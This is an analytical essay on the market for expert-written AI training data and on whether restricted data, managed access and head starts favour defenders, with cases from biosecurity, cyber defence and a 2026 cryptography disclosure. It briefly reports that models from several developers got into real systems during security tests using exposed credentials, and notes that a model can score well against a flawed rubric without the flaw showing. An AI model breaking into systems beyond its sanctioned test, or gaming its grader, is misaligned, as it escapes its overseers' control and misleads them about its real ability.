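If attempts at the lawyer's task meet five criteria on average, training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in an attempt that met eight and less likely to repeat what it did in one that met three. The developer then tests the model on tasks it has not practised.

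Partial credit is useful because this method learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same score. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, work out how often that happens. If a model passes a task 5% of the time and the grader gives only a pass or a fail, then for eight attempts

chance of learning nothing = 0.95⁸ + 0.05⁸ = 66%

A rubric can still rank eight failed attempts by how much each got right, so experts can set tasks that the model almost always fails. Those are often the tasks worth paying for.

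### Prices and spending

Recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for lawyers in October 2026, $170 for some physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Average earnings look much lower. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each a day, so most must work short hours or earn far less than the lawyers.

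Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models, and it pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) gives these figures in a Chinese summary of a financial document that The Information obtained. Surge AI reportedly made more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale AI $870 million. Nobody has published a reliable total for the industry. The Verge's entry for the Online Journalism Awards gives an estimate of $10 billion a year, which it attributes to Mercor but which can only make sense for the whole industry.

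Practice environments are a growing part of this. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Barber and Denain found that most tasks sell for $200 to $2,000, and that a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Simpler copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, according to SemiAnalysis.

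Now suppose a developer wants to buy a skill that it cannot get from public data, and hires 1,000 experts for 100 hours each at $150 an hour:

1,000 × 100 × $150 = $15 million

If the supplier keeps a third of what it charges, as Mercor does, the developer pays $22.5 million. That is about 2% of the sum Anthropic discussed for practice environments, and about 0.1% of the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing power for research and development in 2026. At $2,000 each, $22.5 million buys about 11,000 tasks. Mechanize, which sells such tasks, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing power to train on each one, so training on the tasks could cost more than buying them.

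Price is therefore a weak barrier for a leading developer, but quality may be a stronger one. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Some contractors may ask a chatbot for the answer, in which case the developer pays an expert's rate for text a model wrote. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that developers will come to prefer fewer, better tasks. Mechanize would benefit if they did, but the argument is plausible when the computing power costs more than the task.

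### Evidence that bought material works

Most of the public before-and-after figures come from Surge AI, which trained open models on tasks from its own experts. The office-work results come from *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026).

| Training material | Skill tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 customer-support tasks | New tasks at the same simulated company | 25.4% | 36.8% |
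| 363 office tasks | New office tasks of the same kind | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| 363 office tasks | Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| 1,700 coding tasks | Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| 1,700 coding tasks | Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 67.4% | 82.0% |

These are large gains from small datasets. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports a similar result for following complicated instructions, where about 1,000 expert-written examples raised a model's score on an independent test by 8.4 points.

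Surge sells this material, though, and its experiments had no comparison group that trained on the same number of cheap tasks, so we can't tell how much the experts contributed. In the office experiment, some of the gain may also have come from a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, because the model learned to imitate 3,000 of Kimi's successful attempts before it practised. The coding experiment avoided this problem by using practice alone, and the improvement across its separate sets of test tasks was too large to explain by chance.

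Cheaper training material can also work. *OfficeTown* (2026) trained a small model in AI-generated workplaces, and its score on 79 professional tasks rose from 65.75 to 73.65. That training also relied on stronger models as teachers. A developer that is catching up can use such a teacher, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use and may need people more.

For law, banking and consulting, the public evidence provides only a baseline. Professionals wrote the 480 tasks in Mercor's test *APEX-Agents* (2026), and in January the best models scored between 23% and 27% in each of those fields. Higher scores since then would not show that bought data caused the improvement, because developers don't publish what they buy. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Foody, Mercor's chief executive, writes that the company has more than five million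 experts in its network and a valuation of $20 billion, but he gives no figures for how much the experts' work improved any model.

### What money cannot easily buy

Some experts are not allowed to sell what they know. A former banker can teach a model how to value a company, but can't hand over a client's files. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, a TechCrunch article, describes developers hiring such people partly because their former employers refuse to share data. The line between a general skill and an employer's secret can be hard to draw, but it is clearer for classified information. American officials who handle classified information sign an agreement that binds them for life, and disclosing it can be a crime.

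Other knowledge does not exist yet. No virologist can write down how an untested mutation changes a virus, whatever the hourly rate.

Paying experts also yields only their opinions when the result of a task takes years to appear, as with a peace deal. A model can learn to satisfy a retired mediator's rubric, but if the rubric is wrong about what makes peace last, the model's score will rise without showing the error.

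Finally, experts leave things out because they don't know that they know them. This limit has started to look weaker.

### Learning from what experts do

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether a model could recover tacit knowledge from behaviour. They used short online maths lessons in which a child had just made a mistake, with one reply to each mistake by a novice tutor and one by an expert. An earlier team had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step guide. Cho's team instead gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o and asked it to write out how the experts had decided what to say.

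They then recruited people with no experience of teaching maths, gave them one of the guides or none, and had them respond to new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. Without a guide, the 99 novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. The gap was 0.43 with the experts' own guide, and it disappeared (−0.09) with the guide GPT-4o drew from the conversations. When GPT-4o wrote a guide without seeing any conversations, the gap was 0.48, so the rest of the improvement came from the records of behaviour in those conversations.

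GPT-4o's guide did better than the experts' guide mostly on caring. GPT-4o had noticed that experts praise the child's effort before correcting the answer, which the experts may have thought too obvious to mention. The two guides did not differ significantly in usefulness. One model both wrote the guide and marked the replies, which is a concern, although the team had experienced tutors check the marking criteria and repeated the analysis with other models. The study is good evidence that a model can describe some habits that experts leave out, at least when the whole skill is visible in text. It provides little evidence about skills that depend on touch or on years of watching experiments fail.

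*KUPAS MASTER* (2026) tried something similar with 20 practitioners. An AI agent scored 70.63 without their material, 79.75 when it could search their raw records, and 89.58 when it had a version organised into reusable skills. The organised version beat both alternatives on 176 of 177 questions, a result so uniform that the scoring may have rewarded the format as well as the expertise. The approach still matters for data controls because the agent could use the material without retraining. Anyone with a good set of an expert's records might get much of the benefit from an ordinary commercial model.

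### Diplomats, analysts and laboratory workers

Retired diplomats can stage disputes for an AI mediator to learn from and grade its attempts. Cho's method suggests that a developer could also record novices and veterans handling the same staged dispute, then ask a model what the veterans did differently. The developer still couldn't learn from these role-plays what a government would accept today.

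Former intelligence analysts could not lawfully hand over their old files, but they could write fictional ones. An analyst might write 40 reports about an invented country, having decided beforehand which source is lying. The model would have to identify the liar and estimate the chance of an attack, and its responses would be graded against known answers. This could teach a model to weigh doubtful sources, which is a large part of an analyst's work. However, the exercises would include only deceptions that an analyst had thought of, and the model would still need real reports to judge whether a real neighbour will attack tomorrow.

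Similarly, experts can put only some laboratory knowledge into writing. Palazzolo reports in *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI’s Business Model?* that OpenAI once asked scores of biology PhDs to summarise the available methods for a type of genetic experiment. Written knowledge of this kind is cheap to buy. Experts could also write up failed experiments and what they did next, but they cannot convey manual skills, such as a steady hand, in writing. However, $15 million would pay for nearly eight trials as large as Active Site's, each of which would produce a detailed record of where beginners go wrong.

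So in all three fields, paid experts can probably supply most of the general method, but not information that is still secret or outcomes that nobody has observed. Paying them can remove much of a data bottleneck but does very little about an access bottleneck.

### Which skills attract the money

A founder told Barber and Denain that AI developers "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Treaty verification does badly on both counts because it has few customers and, as we saw, hardly any confirmed violations to score models against.

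Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that current public tests cover 208 of 923 American occupations, counting an occupation as covered if the tests include at least five prompts for one of its tasks. The tests cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics and 33 of 48 in business and finance, but only 15 of 60 in science and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Pay doesn't fully explain the differences, since 10 of 14 community service occupations are covered and doctors earn more than social workers. Ease of testing on a computer probably matters as much. The map leaves out private training data, which could follow a different pattern.

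This bias would be cheap to correct. Fifty former inspectors working 100 hours each at $150 an hour would cost $750,000, which a foundation could afford. The sponsor could give the tasks to every developer, and might pay less that way, because exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Developers would still have to use computing power on the tasks, but they would have less reason to refuse good material that someone else had paid for. Recruiting fifty inspectors who are free to talk might be harder than raising the money.

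### Whether anyone checks the orders

Suppliers of paid experts explain publicly how they vet their workers, but it is much harder to find out whether they vet requests. Although DNA companies can screen orders for dangerous sequences, there seems to be no comparable public standard for screening a developer's request for 500 hours of a virologist's time.

The customers are becoming more varied. Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter, summarises a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data suppliers. The figure is rough, because Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs in the business who worked from market estimates by Tencent and ByteDance executives. Tencent had prepared a request for material on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. Chinese developers accounted for only about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter,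 but The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans an Asian office and wants more Chinese developers as clients.

These requests may be legitimate, since people defending networks also need training material on cybersecurity. But they show a gap in plans to control dangerous data. The Biosecurity Data Levels would restrict what a virologist can do with a dataset, but might not stop the same virologist from writing a rubric that rewards a model for drawing the right conclusions from it.

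Suppliers are a promising place to screen requests for training material, because the buyer has to state fairly plainly which skill it wants, and the experts who fill the request can recognise a dangerous one. But a buyer could evade screening by splitting an order into harmless-looking parts among several suppliers, or by hiring the experts directly. Non-disclosure agreements might discourage a worried contractor from telling anyone. Even inside an AI company, nobody may see every order. The Information reports that individual teams or researchers at some developers sign their own contracts, though OpenAI uses a central team. Suppliers can also lose the material they hold. After an attack through Mercor's software supply chain in March 2026, Meta suspended its work with the company and had not resumed it by July.

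### What the spending implies about generalisation

Heavy spending on specialised data is only weak evidence for the contingent world, in which every improvement "must be paid for", as Epoch AI puts it.

The prices suggest that the distinction between the deep and contingent worlds matters less than it seems for any skill that experts can sell. Suppose training on one occupation didn't improve a model at any other, and a developer bought a separate $22.5 million dataset for each of the 923 occupations on Mercor's map. The bill would be about $21 billion, close to OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for one year. One dataset might not be enough for each occupation, and nobody could manage the quality of 923 projects at once. Still, a rich developer could make a model look general by paying for each skill, even if the model didn't generalise much.

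Surge's results suggest that some transfer does occur. The model that practised office work got better at repairing software, although none of its tasks involved software engineering. It ran a formal test in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) conclude that it had become better at organising and applying knowledge. Mehta and colleagues similarly think the model in the coding experiment learned "a way of finishing work" and already had most of the knowledge it needed.

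That would explain how a few hundred tasks can have such a large effect. Before training, the typical failed attempt on one coding test already passed 86% of the checks for the requested feature. If a task has 20 requirements and the model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each, it completes the whole task 36% of the time. If better habits raise that chance to 98%, it completes the task 67% of the time. But if one requirement depends on a fact the model has never seen and cannot guess, better habits would leave its success rate at zero.

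Developers who buy training data on office tasks for commercial reasons may therefore be speeding up work in fields for which nobody has bought data, including weapons design.

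## Whether unequal access favours states and defenders

Anyone with enough money can hire experts to produce training data, so buying it tends to narrow the gaps between developers. Data that is not for sale could instead favour states and defenders. Governments hold classified intelligence, software companies hold their own source code and network activity logs, and licensed laboratories hold data on dangerous pathogens. Terrorists and criminals have none of this. When two people use equally capable AI systems, the one who can supply such data should get better results. General progress in AI would then help defenders more than attackers, even if no dangerous skill were delayed.

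The argument has four premises: attackers cannot get the material, its holders use it for protection, defenders can act on what they learn before attackers catch up, and the skills that AI models gain from the material do not spread. How far each premise holds depends a lot on who the attacker is.

### Managed access to biological tools

Developers can try to preserve the advantage through *managed access*, giving a tool or dataset only to vetted users, with rules and monitoring that depend on the risk. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes such a scheme for finished AI tools, whereas the Biosecurity Data Levels cover the data used to build them.

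A developer first assigns the tool to one of four risk levels by asking how somebody could misuse it. The level rises if the tool was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or can work across many organisms. The developer then decides whether to hand over the full model or offer it through an API, which lets people send requests to a model running on somebody else's computers.

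| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of one gene therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
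| 4 (high) | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new data on what variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

The API conditions are looser because the developer can watch for unusual requests and cut a user off, but cannot recall a copy of the weights. An API can therefore tighten control while also widening access to scientists who lack the computers or skill to run a model themselves.

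Suppose a vaccine researcher asks to download a level 4 tool. The developer would confirm her university email address, speak to her by video or check her passport, look up her publications, and read her grant documents or call a colleague who knows the project. DNA companies often ask for more before filling a high-risk order, including a signature from a biosafety officer. Lighter checks make some sense for software, because it doesn't supply physical material.

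These checks would stop an anonymous stranger but not a funded virologist who intended harm. Carter and Butchello built the framework from interviews and a workshop, so nobody has yet measured how much misuse it would prevent. Level 2 looks like the weakest part. A broad model can become more dangerous when someone trains it further, as happened when a user added viral data back to Evo 2. Once a few hundred legitimate users hold the weights, little more than a licence stops any of them from passing the model on.

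The scheme also has drawbacks for honest users. Small academic groups with high staff turnover may struggle to maintain even simple checks, and the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over newer ones, particularly in poorer countries. Some foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government. One person Carter and Butchello interviewed said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could make them a target for funding cuts.

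### Giving defenders the strongest models first

In cybersecurity, developers have tried to give defenders a head start. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI, when announcing the broad release of its Astra model, said the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Only trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber capabilities at first, OpenAI said. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that an open letter from the industry in August urged organisations to use the "defenders' window".

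The window helps only those who can repair their systems before it closes:

time exposed = time to repair − head start

If defenders get a comparable model six months before attackers do, a company that can find and fix its flaws in two months is never exposed to the attackers' model. A hospital that needs 18 months is exposed for a year.

Defenders seem to be finding more flaws. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation by early November. These figures don't separate flaws found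 with restricted models from other flaws, and they count the fixes that developers released, whether or not users installed them. A published fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. A better test would count successful attacks on software whose maintainers had early access and on similar software whose maintainers did not.

Three weeks after Horne's warning, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined hacking software, originally written for authorised security tests, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". They did not need restricted models, and they exploited no new weaknesses.

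If attackers succeed with old weaknesses and ordinary models, then keeping the best models from them does little to stop current attacks, which is a problem for the argument that unequal access favours defenders. Attackers can also get commercial models through resellers without passing the developer's checks. But the same evidence suggests that the worst outcome hasn't arrived, since attackers with a stronger model might also be finding new weaknesses.

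Defenders also have to protect every system, whereas an attacker may need only one that is weak. If a company has n systems and each has an independent chance p of missing an important fix, then

chance of at least one gap = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a company has 500 systems and each has a 1% chance of a gap, the chance of at least one gap is 99%. If AI helped the company cut the chance per system to 0.1%, the chance of at least one gap would still be 39%. Getting that down to 5% would take another tenfold cut, to 0.01% per system.

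In most serious attacks, however, getting in is only the first step. Suppose the attacker then has to take five more steps inside the network, each with a 30% chance of setting off an alarm. The chance of completing all five unnoticed is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At this stage a single mistake can defeat the attacker rather than the defender, and the defender's private logs become valuable, provided that a person or an AI system reads them in time.

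That proviso matters because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects this imbalance to increase AI-enabled attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital could lose access to its patient records for a day if its own agent shuts down the wrong machine, so it will probably want a person to approve each step.

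Restricting who uses a model also does not guarantee that the model stays under control. Martin notes that models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, got into real systems during security tests this summer. Most used simple methods, such as logging in with exposed credentials.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

The most important case so far of telling defenders first involved a mathematical finding. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They told the US government and withheld their methods. They also now plan to finish their own move to *post-quantum cryptography* (newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers) in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.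 The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

The companies and the Trump administration had been in private talks since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer called the discovery new and valid. The public heard on 2 December, when US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The defenders who knew first were therefore the US government, a close ally and some large technology companies. Others with just as much to defend, such as a bank in Brazil, found out with the public.

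Secrecy did less damage here than it might have, because defenders can fix the problem without knowing the details. The post-quantum standards use different mathematics, so a company can switch to them without learning what is wrong with the old algorithms. But it can't tell which of its systems it most urgently needs to switch. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST, the agency responsible for civilian cryptography standards, named no algorithms. He fears that a rushed migration will cost more than a planned one and take down important systems. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while investors tried to make sense of the warnings.

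It is also hard to advise defenders without informing attackers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States and protects its secret networks, flagged particular algorithms in published guidance. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from that list that the hidden discovery might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Foreign intelligence agencies can read the same list. Even a rival that learns only that a weakness exists knows that a search could succeed, just as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment benefited from knowing that a bomb was possible.

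The secret may not last, because two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and Google had told the government that it was making progress too, though to a lesser extent. Chinese AI models have also helped researchers at universities in Finland and China find 63 flaws, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). Those flaws are in the newer technologies, so they aren't evidence that anyone in China has found the weaknesses the American companies are keeping secret.

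A head start does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. A spy agency that stored a ministry's encrypted traffic in 2024 can read it once it learns how to break that encryption, even if the ministry has since switched to another kind.

The US government has tried to lengthen the head start by stopping the research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography work at the NSA's request, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. VandeHei writes that one fear among intelligence officials is that China could steal the results. A pause leaves less to steal, but it applies only to the laboratories that agree to it. Since cryptography needs no scarce data, a foreign developer with a good enough model could carry on. The pause also stops the companies from finding further weaknesses that defenders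 need to know about. The joint statement itself cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Earlier in the year, by contrast, Anthropic published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES, because neither attack affected any system in use. It seems sensible to withhold findings only when they put many people at risk and to publish those that endanger nobody, but this rule doesn't settle who decides how long to withhold a finding or who learns of it in the meantime.

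### Insiders and thieves

The assumption that attackers cannot get the material is most clearly wrong when the attacker works for the organisation that holds it. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later judged the scientific evidence weaker than the FBI had suggested. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the know-how, authorisation and material, so checks on outsiders would not have stopped him.

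The formula for unpatched systems also applies to people with access to a dataset. If 1,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaking or selling the data in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 39%. With 50 people, it is 2.5%. This favours controlling a narrow set of data over a broad one, because far more people need access to a broad set.

Governments lose secrets as well. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, which criminals and other states could then use. WannaCry, a worm that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals, spread through a flaw that one of those tools exploited. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the worm spread, but many defenders were still hit, which is a reason to doubt that the current migration will go smoothly.

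### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who can't steal a model may still be able to copy some of its skills. In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The developer doesn't need the strong model's weights or its training data. If a laboratory trained a model on restricted pathogen data and then let anybody question it, people who never saw the data could get part of what the model had learned from its answers.

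On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. That seems more likely, because those developers also spend heavily on buying training data.

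Usage limits slow a copier only if the developer knows who its customers are. Suppose a copier wants a million answers and each account can request 1,000 a day. One account would need almost three years, but 100 accounts under false names would need only ten days. Managed access helps because the copier would have to get each false customer through the checks. A few hundred trusted users are also much easier to watch than a few million anonymous ones.

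Distillation transfers only skills that show up in a model's answers, so it can remove a data bottleneck but not an access bottleneck. A copy of a government's AI adviser would write like the original and perhaps reason like it, but it would not receive new intelligence reports. Similarly, a copy of a company's model would not see the company's network logs. The advantages in the hopeful argument that depend on current information are therefore probably the hardest to copy.

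### Personal data in commercial models

Some sensitive material has already spread. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that policymakers worry too much about hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear uses of AI and too little about its use to find and target people. Commercial models learn from personal information that developers scrape from the web or buy from data brokers. An adversary could use such a model to help identify targets, and limits on computing power or on the release of weights would not remove the information. The paper concludes that developers may have to keep personal data out of commercial models, and that armed forces may have to keep their own systems separate from those models.

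The argument extends data controls to personal data that nobody classifies as secret. The evidence on how much models add to targeting is weaker. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that the targeting systems they describe in Gaza, such as Lavender, were not general commercial models. An attacker also needs to know where a person is today, and a model trained last year can't supply that. A model could still help sort through phone records or social media posts that the attacker obtains elsewhere. In that case, the fresh data would matter more than what the model learned in training, and removing personal data from training would protect privacy more than it would prevent targeting.

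### Which attackers each input holds back

States hold most of the scarce inputs, and some have used them for offensive purposes. The Soviet Union built an anthrax weapons plant at Stepnogorsk after signing the treaty that bans biological weapons. A national laboratory can use the same mutation data for vaccines or for weapons, and an outsider may not be able to tell which. Managed access generally treats affiliation with a recognised institution as a sign of good faith. This is a reasonable way to screen individuals, but it does not protect against the institution's own government.

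Nobody has measured how much each input constrains each type of attacker, so the ratings below are judgements.

| Input | Individual | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted pathogen data | Strong barrier, except for insiders | Strong barrier, and little profit in overcoming it | Weak barrier, because a state can make or steal the data |
| Laboratory know-how | Strong for beginners, absent for trained scientists | Moderate, because secrecy makes hiring hard | Moderate at first, weak over several years |
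| A target's private code and logs | Strong | Moderate, because stolen passwords are for sale | Moderate, because a state can afford a long intrusion |
| The strongest AI models | Strong while only vetted users have them | Moderate, because of illegal resellers | Depends on the state's own developers and on theft |
| Classified intelligence | Strong | Strong | Each state has its own but lacks its rivals' |

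Controls on scarce inputs work best against a lone outsider who wants to cause a pandemic. That person needs data, skill and equipment, and lacking any one of them may stop the attempt. The same person could still do a lot of ordinary harm online with an open model.

Criminal groups mostly want money, and they can make it without scarce inputs. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Against these groups, installing known fixes promptly would probably prevent more harm than any restriction on data.

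Restrictions mainly add delay and expense for a capable state, which can fund a laboratory, train a model, recruit an insider or wait. Other governments have to rely on deterrence, inspections and the state's own fear of a weapon it can't control. A poor or isolated state may be more like a well-funded criminal group. States and non-state groups can also overlap, since a state can pass its tools to a group it supports.

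### Power for those who control access

Whoever decides which people see a dangerous finding or use a restricted model gains power over everyone else. VandeHei writes that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The agency may well be right about those models, but outsiders can't check because they don't know which ones the government objected to or why.

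The NSA is now considering rules that would go further, according to Reuters' sources. They might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users can do, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. The NSA has shown its proposals to AI companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the government is right to decide "who sees what when". A clearance requirement would be the strictest US restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many encryption programs.

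A first look would give the NSA a conflict of interest, because it could use a weakness to read other people's messages until someone fixed it. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer. He also thinks the government's process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws leans towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The NSA did urge a faster migration, which will reduce its own ability to eavesdrop. That is evidence of good faith, though the agency may have done so because it expected the secret to get out.

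Control over access can also silence critics. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details have sworn to keep them secret and risk losing access to the biggest news of their careers if they speak. People trust an encryption method because many independent experts have tried to break it and failed. If only cleared researchers could use the best tools for testing encryption, foreign governments and companies would have less reason to trust American standards.

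Some safeguards would require giving up little secrecy. The government could publish its criteria for holding back a model and the number of models it has held back, and let a company appeal to somebody outside the NSA, much as scientists could appeal under the proposal for a Pathogen Data Board. It could also set a date for publishing the details of a weakness. Researchers who find software flaws often give the maker about 90 days to fix them before publishing. Cryptography would need far longer, but a deadline of a few years would still prevent the details from staying secret indefinitely.

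### What secrecy does to rival states

A capability that one country considers defensive can look like a threat to another. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, which found that Chinese military researchers fear American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles. An American official might see better analysis of satellite images as a way to verify treaties or get early warning of an attack, but a Chinese planner has to consider that it could also guide a first strike.

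Secrecy makes this worse because Chinese planners have to prepare for what American systems might be able to do. Suppose China has 100 mobile launchers and wants at least 20 to survive an attack. If American AI could help find and destroy half of them, 50 would survive and China would need no more. But if its planners feared that AI could help destroy 90%, they would expect only 10 to survive and would want 200 launchers. They might build the extra 100 even if the true figure was 50%. The same fear would make China less willing to accept monitoring under an arms treaty.

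The United States could try to reassure China by showing what its systems can't do. But a convincing demonstration would reveal where the gaps are, and China could then hide its missiles in them. The cryptography disclosure has a similar problem. A government that isn't an American ally knows that some of the encryption it uses is weak and that the NSA probably knows which. It can switch to the new standards, but those are also American, and it would have to trust American agencies and companies that they are safe.
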